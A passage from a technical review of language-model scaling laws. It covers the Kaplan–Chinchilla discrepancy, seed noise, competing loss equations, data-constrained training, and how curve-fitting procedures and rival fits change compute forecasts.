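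Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to learning rate decay, because Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the decay schedule to the length of each run. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs, using models with 5 to 901 million parameters and two collections of text. They started with a set-up like Kaplan and colleagues' and changed one thing at a time.

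| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer included in compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Decay also matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting exponents are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' value was 0.88 before they adjusted it for batch size, which reduced it to 0.73.

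The largest change came from correcting an accounting error: Kaplan and colleagues left out the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. This layer accounts for 94% of the parameters that should count toward compute in Porian and colleagues' smallest model, but only 8% in their largest. Leaving it out makes model size and compute both appear to grow faster than they do, but doesn't affect the measured amount of data. As a result, it seems that a larger share of any extra compute should go to model size.

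The next problem was that Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup, about 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens of training, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to get past the warmup. This made the optimal amount of data look too large at small budgets, and so it seemed to grow too slowly as compute increased. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

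Matching learning-rate decay to each run made little difference, and the final set-up came close to Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent with no decay at all, which contradicts their explanation. Tuning the other settings mattered more. The original batch size of about 524,000 tokens would give a model with 5 million parameters only about 200 updates. Porian and colleagues' tuned batch for that model was less than a tenth as large, and its learning rate was about four times the original. They searched for settings only on the smaller models and extrapolated to the rest. The search used slightly more compute than one of their scaling experiments, though they later found that about 7% of that compute would have been enough.

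In their loss measurements, shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest compute budgets but made little difference at the largest. The accounting error happened to hide this tilt. The original set-up overstated the loss of small runs but also understated their compute, so its curve of loss against compute closely overlapped the fully corrected one, even though the two set-ups gave very different advice about model size.

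Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They assumed Hoffmann and colleagues' law was correct and simulated models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range. They left out the embedding parameters, which represent the tokens of the vocabulary and make up a larger share of small models. This raised the exponent from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which published coefficients they used. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Using one learning rate for every model, instead of the best rate for each, raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58.

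Pearce and Song compared their result with the adjusted exponent of 0.73, so they could explain the gap mainly by how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Porian and colleagues also explained the unadjusted exponent, and to do that they had to find the warmup problem.

These results seem to conflict with Lourie and colleagues' finding that the way of counting parameters hardly matters, but that finding concerns how well a law predicts loss. The overlapping curves show that similar losses can go with very different recommended model sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues' own result is less fragile. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the parameter counts behind it and found that the main conclusions survived sizable changes. Additive and systematic errors affected the conclusions most, and could make the best number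 of tokens per parameter appear to change with scale.

### Whether small models are too unreliable

Some researchers have concluded that laws fitted only to small models are untrustworthy. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, only 13 of which trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. They also trained their own models, with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the additive law to different subsets of them. Leaving out the models above about 100 million parameters greatly changed the predicted best number of tokens per parameter.

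Tuning changed the results dramatically in their experiments too. They compared a law based on the best learning rate for each run with laws that used one rate throughout. The law that fit its own runs most closely used a single rate, the one that suited the billion-parameter models. So a close fit is weak evidence of good tuning, although Porian and colleagues suggest that a smooth, predictable loss curve is a sign of it.

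Lourie and colleagues reply that small models seem unreliable because researchers rarely tune them enough. Their own results support this over a limited range, since a law fitted to models with at most 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss at 268 million, which is only 8 times as many parameters, or 64 times the compute. In their survey, Li and colleagues took on a harder problem by using the fitted laws to choose model sizes at budgets as large as that of Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters. Good tuning makes small models useful for predicting the loss of somewhat larger ones, but nobody has shown that it makes them reliable for choosing model sizes at the largest scales.

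### Seed noise

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different losses, because the seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a model with about 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens with five different seeds, and the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0027 nats. The limited size of the held-out text contributed only 0.0006 nats, so almost all of the variation came from the seeds.

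Noise of this size matters little for a forecast of total loss. Under the re-estimated law, such a model has an excess loss of about 1.6 nats, and the noise is about 0.2% of that, far less than the tuning errors in the table above. The noise matters much more when a developer compares two methods whose losses are close.

Suppose a new method lowers the loss by 0.004 nats and the developer trains n models with each method, using different seeds. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

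SE = 0.0027 × √(2/n)

With one seed per method, the standard error is 0.0038, almost as large as the gain, and the worse method would appear better about 15% of the time. For the gain to be at least two standard errors, the standard error must be at most 0.002, which requires at least 2 × (0.0027/0.002)² = 3.6 seeds per method. The developer therefore needs four seeds per method, or eight runs in total.

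Four seeds per method is a minimum, and even then the measured gain would exceed two standard errors only slightly more than half the time, because noise can make a real gain look smaller. Eight seeds per method would raise that chance to about 80%. A gain half as large would need 15 seeds per method just to equal two standard errors.

The noise estimate behind these numbers is itself uncertain. With only five seeds, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.0016 to 0.0078. Ajroldi and colleagues found up to three times as much noise at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes, and at three times the noise the same comparison would take 33 seeds per method. Noise also varies with the training text. For runs with a loss of about 3, Porian and colleagues put the standard deviation at 0.002 on RefinedWeb and 0.01 on OpenWebText2. They also found more noise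 at higher losses, so the smallest pilot runs tend to be the noisiest. Choshen and colleagues cite differences of up to 3.5% between restarts in published work, which would be about 0.1 nats at a loss of 3. That is an extreme, not a standard deviation, but because noise can be this large, a developer should measure it in its own set-up rather than borrow a figure.

Noise also interferes with tuning. When Ajroldi and colleagues repeated a search with four seeds, the best batch size switched between 32 and 64. They cut the standard deviation of the chosen batch size from 18 to 7 by fitting a quadratic surface to all the losses and taking its lowest point. Picking the lowest loss from a large search also favors lucky runs. If 20 configurations were equally good and had this much noise, the lowest of their losses would be about 0.005 nats below their average. Rerunning the selected configuration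 with new seeds would remove this bias.

### Repeating the whole set of pilot runs

A developer can see the combined effect of imperfect tuning and noise by repeating the entire pilot study. Lourie and colleagues did a version of this by drawing independent samples of 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and fitting a separate law to each. The laws agreed well near the pilot runs but diverged at larger scales, and their estimates of the irreducible loss E varied widely.

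E is hard to estimate from such small models because their losses are still far above it. Under the re-estimated law, a model with 34 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter has an excess loss of about 2.4 nats, which is more than E. As in the earlier example, an error in E can go unnoticed in the pilot runs and then bias the forecast. Extrapolating from the 34-million-parameter model to Chinchilla would also span a factor of more than 4 million in compute.

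Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a model by its predicted loss at sizes far beyond the pilot runs. Their own comparison of normalization layers relies mainly on results near the sizes they trained. They consider estimates of E unreliable until the pilot runs are large enough for the curve to start leveling off.

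## Choosing the equation

Pilot runs rarely show which equation is right, because several equations can fit the same losses but predict different losses for the target run. Suppose the true loss is 2 + c^(−0.1), where c is a run's compute divided by that of the largest pilot run. The loss is then 3.585 at c = 0.01 and 3 at c = 1. A developer who overlooks the irreducible loss of 2 might fit a pure power law to these two points, which gives 3 × c^(−0.0387). At c = 0.1, the two curves differ by only about 0.02 nats (3.259 against 3.279). At c = 1,000, the power law predicts 2.30, which is about 0.20 nats below the true loss of 2.50.

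To reach 2.30, the developer would need about 190,000 times the compute of the largest pilot run, rather than 1,000 times. A third pilot run at c = 0.1 could expose the mistake, because the right and wrong curves differ there by 0.02 nats, several times the seed noise that Ajroldi and colleagues measured. But if poor tuning raised that run's excess loss by 1.6%, its loss would fall on the wrong curve.

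Researchers often don't choose an equation by comparing candidates. In Li and colleagues' survey of scaling-law research, 45 of the 51 papers fit some kind of power law, and the exact form may come from intuition, earlier work or existing code.

### The main forms

The table lists the main candidates. Farseer and Skaling are recent laws that change how model size and data combine. In the broken power law, x can be any single quantity, such as compute or the amount of training data.

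| Form | Equation | Coefficients | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | L = A/C^α | 2 | Loss falls toward zero at a constant rate |
| Additive law | L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 | Size and data lower the loss independently |
| Kaplan's coupled law | L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D | 4 | Size and data interact, and there is no irreducible loss |
| Skaling | L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k | 6 | One exponent, k, describes the whole interaction |
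| Farseer | L = F(N) + G(N)/D^H(N) | 9 | The benefit of more data changes with model size |
| Broken power law, one break | L = E + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f) | 6 | The slope changes around x = d |

The pure power law is usually a poor choice for language models, because text has an irreducible loss. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared how well several equations predicted the losses of five language models as the amount of training data grew. Adding a constant to the power law cut the error by a factor of 10 to 22.

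The additive law includes this constant, but its size and data terms are independent. With Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients, growing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.197 nats, whether it trains on 2 billion tokens or 200 billion. Kaplan and colleagues' law instead adds the two penalties and raises the sum to a power, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much data it trains on.

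### How model size and data interact

A developer can test the additive law's assumption that model size and data affect loss independently without choosing another equation. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models of the same size, one trained on √2 times as much data as the other, and subtracted one loss from the other. This cancels any part of the loss that depends only on model size. Under the additive law, the difference for a given amount of data would be the same at every model size, but it varied systematically.

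They therefore fitted a separate power law in D at each size and described how its coefficients change with N. In the resulting Farseer law, F, G and H each have the form exp(aN^p + b). They trained about 1,000 models and tested the law on six runs not used in the fit, including a 25.1-billion-parameter model. The average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive law. The additive law captures an average effect of data across the fitted sizes, so it is most accurate near the middle of that range and less accurate toward the ends, where extrapolation begins.

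In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) get a similar interaction with one extra coefficient. Their law keeps the additive law's irreducible loss and separate exponents but adds the outer exponent, k, from Kaplan's law. It reduces to the additive law when k = 1 and to Kaplan's when E = 0 and β = 1. When k is below 1, extra parameters help more if the model also has more data. Fitted to their own runs, the law predicts that growing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.07 nats at 2 billion tokens and 0.30 at 200 billion. The additive law fitted to the same runs predicts a reduction of 0.24 at both token counts.

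They tested the laws on two grids of runs. The Farseer grid has 404 runs, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters trained on 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. Their own SK-Grid has 134 runs, with models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters trained on 316 million to 316 billion tokens. They fitted each law to part of a grid and measured its average percentage error on held-out runs.

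| Grid | Held-out runs | Additive | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Within the fitted range | 0.77% | 1.73% | 0.41% |
| Farseer | Larger models | 1.48% | 2.37% | 0.47% |
| Farseer | More data | 1.98% | 4.13% | 0.88% |
| Farseer | Far beyond the range | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |
| SK-Grid | Within the fitted range | 0.81% | 1.66% | 0.33% |
| SK-Grid | Larger models | 0.83% | 0.90% | 0.39% |
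| SK-Grid | More data | 1.44% | 4.45% | 0.58% |
| SK-Grid | Far beyond the range | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |

Skaling's error was a half to a third of the additive law's when either model size or data went beyond the fitted range. The results far beyond that range are less clear, because Skaling was seven times as accurate as the additive law on SK-Grid but hardly better on the Farseer grid, and the tests used only three runs on SK-Grid and seven on Farseer.

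Videau and colleagues also fitted the laws using only two edges of each grid: the smallest models trained on varying amounts of data, and models of varying sizes trained on little data. These runs used about a tenth of the Farseer grid's compute and a fifth of SK-Grid's. Skaling's error on the farthest runs was 1.5% on Farseer and 1.2% on SK-Grid, while the additive law's rose to 9.8% and 14.6%. A suitable equation can therefore make low-compute pilot runs much more useful.

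The interaction almost disappears on other data. For a set of models trained on code and for Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and Skaling was sometimes less accurate than the additive law. Videau and colleagues suspect that differences in tuning explain part of the variation, since badly chosen hyperparameters can hide or distort the interaction.

Forecasts from the two laws can also diverge when they are fitted to real runs. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which is inside SK-Grid, both give a loss of about 2.64. At 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the additive law gives 2.17 and Skaling gives 2.07. At 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, they give about 1.85 and 1.50, respectively. Much of this gap comes from the irreducible loss, which is 1.75 in the additive fit and 1.14 in the Skaling fit. The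 runs are too small to determine which value is closer to the true one.

The recommended model size also depends on the equation. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the additive law fitted to the Farseer grid gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter. Skaling gives 20 to 40, as does an estimate that Videau and colleagues made directly from the slopes of the measured losses. Li and colleagues, using the Farseer law, had concluded that the best ratio rises steadily with compute. Under Skaling, it falls with compute on the Farseer grid but rises on SK-Grid.

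### Curves that change slope

A single power law describes only part of a learning curve. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) divides the curve into an early plateau where the model does little better than guessing, a middle stretch where excess loss falls as a power law, and a late plateau near the irreducible loss. The slope can also change partway, for example when a model begins to master a new skill.

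A broken power law joins several power laws smoothly. In the equation above, the slope on a log-log plot is c₀ before the break and c₀ + c₁ after it, while f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three coefficients. Caballero and colleagues found that broken laws extrapolated best on 75% of 20 language tasks, including some that measure loss and others that measure test errors. For language-model loss, the broken law beat a power law with a constant on four of the five models, but always by less than a factor of two.

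More importantly, a broken law cannot reliably locate a break that the pilot runs have not reached. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only after including runs with at least 720 examples. A developer with only smaller runs would have had no way to choose d or c₁.

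### When the data runs out

An equation can also fail because the target run differs in kind from the pilot runs. The additive law assumes that every token is new. If a developer has a fixed collection of text and keeps adding compute, the model must train on the same text for several full passes, called epochs. Eventually the model starts to memorize the text, and its loss on held-out text rises.

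Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, studied this case with models of 30 million to 398 million parameters, mostly trained for 2 to 64 epochs on 25 million to 400 million unique tokens. They started from a law by Lovelace and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs. The last term is an overfitting penalty that grows with the number of epochs and the size of the model. If a developer's pilot runs all use a single epoch, R − 1 is zero, so the penalty is too. The developer therefore cannot use those runs to estimate P, δ, γ or κ, or to learn the effect of repeating data, even if the equation fits them very well.

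This law also has a problem, because with the coefficients that Lovelace and colleagues published, it predicts that the best achievable loss from training on 100 million unique tokens stops falling at roughly 10¹⁸ FLOPs and then rises. Baron and colleagues attribute this partly to earlier researchers keeping weight decay fixed. Weight decay shrinks the parameters during training, which limits memorization, and larger models and more epochs need more of it. Baron and colleagues also added a term for ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models.

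With adjusted weight decay and ensembles, the loss kept falling as compute grew. On 100 million tokens, the older recipe reached its lowest loss of 3.35 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The new recipe reached 3.27 at that budget and less than 3.20 at 10²⁰, which is 12 times the largest budget used for the fit. With adjusted weight decay but no ensembles, the measured loss diverged from the forecast at larger budgets and began to rise.

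The best model size also depends on the equation. The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives one size for a fixed dataset, however much compute is available. In Baron and colleagues' law, the best size and number of epochs grow with compute and then level off, after which most additional compute goes to adding models to the ensemble. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that, on 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs roughly halves for each tenfold increase in model size.

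*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) extends its law to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOPs. The usual rule gives 250 billion parameters for that much text, while the paper's law gives about 7,000 times as many, summed over the ensemble. This figure is a weak basis for planning because it extrapolates to a dataset 12,500 times as large as any in the experiments and to a billion times the compute of the largest test.

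### Flexible and rigid equations

A flexible equation can match more curves, so it is less likely to exclude the true one. But it also has more coefficients to estimate from the same runs, which makes the forecast less certain.

In the earlier example of three pilot runs, the forecast has a standard error of 0.006 nats if the developer knows E. If the developer has to estimate E from the same runs, the standard error rises to about 0.075 nats. Fixing E at a value 0.03 nats too low causes an error of only 0.014 nats. So with this few runs, a slightly wrong equation can give a better forecast than a correct one with an extra coefficient to estimate.

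Statistical scores such as AICc are meant to balance the two risks by rewarding a close fit and penalizing extra coefficients. With 20 pilot runs, the nine-coefficient Farseer law would have to cut the additive law's sum of squared errors by a factor of almost four to get a better score. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) used AICc to compare four forms and chose a broken law for the amount of data and a power law with a constant for model size. But AICc is calculated only from completed runs, so it cannot show that the same form will hold at the target.

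The number of coefficients in an equation also matters less than what they allow it to fit. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fitted six equations to nine sets of runs, five of them from published language-model studies. Their own law has eight coefficients, includes a penalty for overfitting, and prevents the predicted loss from exceeding that of random guessing. The table shows typical errors on the roughly 10% of runs that used the most compute in each published set.

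| Equation | Coefficients | Hoffmann | Muennighoff | Gadre | Porian | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 2.3% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| Farseer | 9 | 1.5% | 9.8% | 3.7% | 8.4% | 0.7% |
| Broken, two breaks | 9 | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Bryant and Liu | 8 | 0.8% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 0.5% |

The broken law did badly here, probably because it combines size and data into a single quantity and so cannot describe their separate effects. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends broken laws to several inputs. The extended laws can describe overfitting, but they require many more coefficients.

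The Farseer law did well on its own grid in this test, but it did worse than the additive law in most of Videau and colleagues' tests on the same grid. The choice of held-out runs explains part of the difference. When Videau and colleagues held out the runs that used the most compute at each ratio of tokens to parameters, the Farseer law's error was 0.80%, compared with 2.34% for the additive law and 0.60% for Skaling. They also found the Farseer law's nine coefficients hard to fit. In all three papers that introduced a new law for size and data, the new law did best overall, so a developer has reason to repeat the comparison on its own runs.

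### What the residuals reveal

A residual is a run's measured loss minus the loss the fitted equation predicts. If the equation is right, the residuals should be about as large as seed noise and show no pattern across size, data or compute. A high overall score is not enough to show that the equation is right. The additive law explained 99.5% of the variation in losses within the Farseer grid, but its errors grew outside the grid.

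Certain patterns point to particular mistakes:

- **Positive at both ends and negative in the middle, when plotted against compute.** The real curve flattens more than the fitted one, often because the equation has no irreducible loss or sets it too low. If the developer in the opening example fitted a power law to runs at c = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the middle loss would be about 0.014 nats below the line and the outer two about 0.007 above it.
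- **Negative at both ends and positive in the middle.** The real curve gets steeper relative to the fitted one. The irreducible loss may be too high, or the slope may have changed.
- **A saddle across model size and data.** The additive law gives losses that are too high when size and data are both small or both large, and too low when one is large and the other small. This is the pattern to expect when the two interact as in Skaling with k below 1.
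- **The same sign in all the largest runs.** The slope may be starting to change, which matters more for the forecast than a similar error among the smallest runs.

Tuning errors can produce the same patterns, so a developer who sees one should retune or repeat the runs behind it before adding a coefficient to account for it.

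## Fitting the equation and finding the rival fits

Once a developer has chosen an equation, a fitting program searches for the coefficients that best match the pilot runs. Many papers barely describe this step, even though the program can stop before it reaches the best match and its settings can change the answer. Very different coefficients can also match the same runs almost equally well. The usual program returns only one set of coefficients, with no warning of these problems, whether an agent or a person runs it.

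### The standard procedure

The most common procedure comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. For the additive law, it works as follows:

1. For each run, take the logarithm of the predicted loss and subtract the logarithm of the measured loss. The difference, z, is roughly the percentage error. A prediction of 2.02 for a run with a loss of 2.00 gives z = 0.00995, or about 1%.
2. Turn each z into a penalty with the Huber formula below, and add up the penalties. The total is the fitting loss, which measures how badly the equation matches the pilot runs.
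3. Choose a grid of starting values for the five coefficients. Hoffmann and colleagues used six values each for log A and log B and five each for log E, α and β, which makes 6 × 6 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 4,500 starting points.
4. From each starting point, run L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses the slope of the fitting loss to move toward lower values. It stops when further steps bring almost no improvement.
5. Keep the result with the lowest fitting loss.

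The Huber formula is

Huber(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise

with δ = 0.001. Errors below 0.1% therefore count by their square, and larger ones roughly in proportion to their size. A run that is 10% off adds about ten times as much to the fitting loss as a run that is 1% off. With squared errors it would add a hundred times as much, so a single failed run could bend the whole curve.

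The grid is necessary because the fitting loss can have several low points, and L-BFGS finds one near where it starts, which may not be the lowest. Researchers still use this recipe outside language modeling. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) applies it, with 4,500 starting points, to a model trained on data from biological cells.

### An optimizer that stopped too early

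Hoffmann and colleagues' fit went wrong at the fourth step. Besiroglu and colleagues found the problem without the original data. They converted a scatter plot of the training runs in Hoffmann's paper into a format that lists the position and color of every point. The position gave each run's model size and compute, and the color gave its loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, left out five with unusually high losses, and applied the standard procedure to the other 240.

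Their coefficients matched the runs far better than the published ones did. Most of the difference came from rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28, but a comment in the paper's source file gives 0.2849. For a run with 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data penalty 13% too large, or about 0.04 nats. This error is larger than the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. Restoring the missing digits closed 87% of the gap in log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed losses are under each fit.

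The rest of the difference came from the optimizer stopping too early. The optimizer stops when its progress falls below a fixed threshold, and Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of summing them. With more than 400 runs, averaging made every improvement more than 400 times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before reaching the best fit. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this explanation.

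The unfinished fit also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, and a model with 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods both gave a ratio of about 20, as does the re-estimated law. The three methods therefore agree once the optimizer has finished.

Early stopping also explains the implausibly narrow confidence range for the exponent a. Researchers often estimate such ranges with a bootstrap. They draw a new set of runs at random from the completed ones, allowing duplicates, then refit the equation, and repeat this many times. The spread of the refitted coefficients shows how uncertain they are. If the optimizer stops early every time, the coefficients hardly move from their starting values, so the spread is tiny.

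Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to 4,000 such sets and let the optimizer finish. The standard error of a was 0.018, which makes an 80% confidence range about 0.05 wide, or 50 times the published width of 0.001. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published range would take about 50² = 2,500 times their 240 runs, or 600,000. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

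A few runs can change the fit a lot. The five excluded runs all had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the additive law fits them badly. Including them raises B from 2,085 to 12,530, β from 0.366 to 0.452 and E from 1.82 to 1.89. The best ratio of tokens to parameters changes only from about 20 to 26, but the predicted loss for Chinchilla rises by 0.04 nats. The Huber formula limits the influence of such runs but doesn't remove it.

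### Settings that change the answer

Readers often can't check for problems like these. Of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey, *(Mis)Fitting*, only 28 describe how they fitted their curves and only 19 provide their analysis code.

The survey tests how much the unreported choices matter by refitting scaling laws while changing one setting at a time. It uses up to three sets of runs: the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs, Porian and colleagues' runs, and its own. It then compares the optimal model sizes and amounts of data calculated from each fit.

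Starting values had a large effect on the fitted law. On the Chinchilla runs, a search that began at Hoffmann and colleagues' published coefficients ended almost exactly there, although the full grid of 4,500 starting points found a lower fitting loss. A developer who starts from someone else's law may therefore appear to confirm it. On Porian and colleagues' runs, four of the five starting methods gave nearly the same law. The exception picked the grid point with the lowest fitting loss and optimized only from there. On their own runs, Li and colleagues found that the full grid often gave the law furthest from Hoffmann and colleagues', which they take as a sign that the fitting loss has many local minima.

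The agents often judged a fit by how close it came to the published Chinchilla law, which is a weak test because that law was itself a poor fit. The fitting loss is a better guide to how well the optimizer has fitted the equation, but it can't show whether the equation is right. Some equations gave absurd results whatever the settings. For example, Kaplan and colleagues' coupled law consistently implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point.

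Changing how the program scores errors had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues compared the Huber penalty on logarithms with squared errors, absolute errors and a Huber penalty on the raw losses. The recommended amounts of data still covered a wide range, and no scoring method shifted them in a consistent direction. The same was true of the optimizers they tried, which were L-BFGS with different stopping thresholds, the closely related BFGS, nonlinear least squares and a plain search over a dense grid. Many of the optimizers agreed, but which ones disagreed depended on the data.

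*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) gives a milder example. It fits the additive law to the same runs twice, with L-BFGS and the Huber penalty and then with a least-squares program. The first fit's average error, converted from Huber penalties, was about 0.9% on the fitted runs and about 9% on one set of held-out runs with up to 1,024 times the compute. The second fit's errors, converted the same way, were about 1.0% and 11%. Changing the program affected the error much less than extrapolating to the larger runs did.

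Li and colleagues also tested whether adding checkpoints from partway through training would stabilize the fit. It sometimes did, depending on the other settings. Choshen and colleagues found that checkpoints clearly improved forecasts, but they scored predicted losses, while Li and colleagues compared recommended sizes, which are more sensitive to small changes in the fit.

They recommend using a dense grid of starting points and fitting fewer coefficients at a time. One way to fit fewer is to assume that α and β are equal. Czech and colleagues use another. Once the exponents are fixed, E, A and B enter the additive law only as multipliers, so ordinary least squares can find them directly and the program has to search only over α and β. But this method requires squared errors on the raw losses, and the researchers cited below who describe it have found, anecdotally, that using errors on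 the logarithms of the losses leads to better extrapolation.

### Different fits that match the same runs

Even if the developer avoids all these problems and finds the best possible fit, other sets of coefficients may match the pilot runs almost as well, because a change in one coefficient can offset a change in another. The table shows two curves of the form L = E + A/C^s. The first follows the re-estimated Chinchilla law with compute divided optimally. The second has an irreducible loss 0.1 nats lower and a correspondingly shallower slope.

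| Curve | E | s | Loss at 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.817 | 0.178 | 3.490 | 2.927 | 2.553 | 2.032 |
| Second | 1.717 | 0.164 | 3.486 | 2.931 | 2.549 | 1.986 |

At the three pilot scales, the curves differ by at most 0.004 nats. That is little more than the seed noise Ajroldi and colleagues measured, so three ordinary runs could not reliably distinguish the curves. At 10²³ FLOPs, the curves differ by 0.046 nats. If the first curve is correct, reaching the loss that the second predicts would take almost four times the planned compute.

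Videau and colleagues saw this trade-off in real training runs. On the Farseer grid, fitting the additive law gave an irreducible loss of 0.45, while fitting their own Skaling law gave 0.03. They do not believe the true value is close to zero, because the data determined the total loss but not how much of it was irreducible.

The additive law is especially prone to such trade-offs. Kricheli and colleagues calculate that its condition number, with all five coefficients free, is more than 100,000 times that of Kaplan and colleagues' law. Adding terms makes the trade-offs worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) derives a law with three power-law terms plus an irreducible loss, and warns against fitting it directly to a narrow range of pilot sizes. It suggests widening the range or fitting a simpler three-coefficient curve.

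In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how far apart the rival forecasts can be. They used four published sets of pilot runs, which they call scaling ladders.

| Ladder | Runs fitted | Compute of the pilot runs (FLOPs) | 300 times the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ to 3.0 × 10²¹ | 9.0 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ to 1.0 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
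| Apple's DCLM runs | 149 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²³ |

They first fitted the additive law to each ladder using the standard procedure with 3,125 starting points. Then they looked for other sets of coefficients whose fitting loss was at least as low as the standard fit's. Among these, they kept the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss for a run with 300 times the compute of the largest pilot run and 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who judges by fitting loss has no reason to prefer the standard fit to either of them.

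Reaching the same target loss would take 14 times as much compute under the pessimistic fit as under the optimistic one on the ladder where the two were closest, and 146 times as much on the ladder where they were furthest apart. Mlodozeniec and Frei found these fits with a local search that could have missed more extreme ones, so the true gaps may be larger.

Part of the disagreement comes from poor optimization. Depending on the ladder, the standard fit's loss was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, and the higher that loss, the more rival fits qualify. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the penalties over the runs and kept the optimizer's default settings, so some of the excess may come from the same kind of early stopping that affected Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. More starting points usually narrowed the gap, but on the Llama 3 ladder, a grid of 32 happened to find a better fit than the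 grid of 3,125.

### Why small differences in loss become large differences in compute

A 146-fold disagreement sounds as if the two curves must be far apart, but they need not be, because loss falls so slowly with compute. Under the re-estimated law, a developer who wants to cut the excess loss from x₁ to x₂ must multiply compute by

(x₁/x₂)^(1/0.178) ≈ (x₁/x₂)^5.6

Halving the excess loss therefore takes about 49 times as much compute. At 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, 300 times the compute of the largest Chinchilla pilot run, the excess loss is about 0.145 nats. Using 14 times as much compute would lower the loss by only 0.054 nats, and using 146 times as much would lower it by 0.085 nats, or about 4% of the total loss. The rival fits have different slopes and irreducible losses, so these figures indicate only the rough size of the effect.

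The same error in loss also corresponds to a larger error in compute as models grow, because less excess loss remains. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats takes about 8% more compute at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs but 165% more at 10²⁶ FLOPs. A forecast within 1% of the measured loss may therefore be off by a factor of several in compute.

### Fits within 1% of the best

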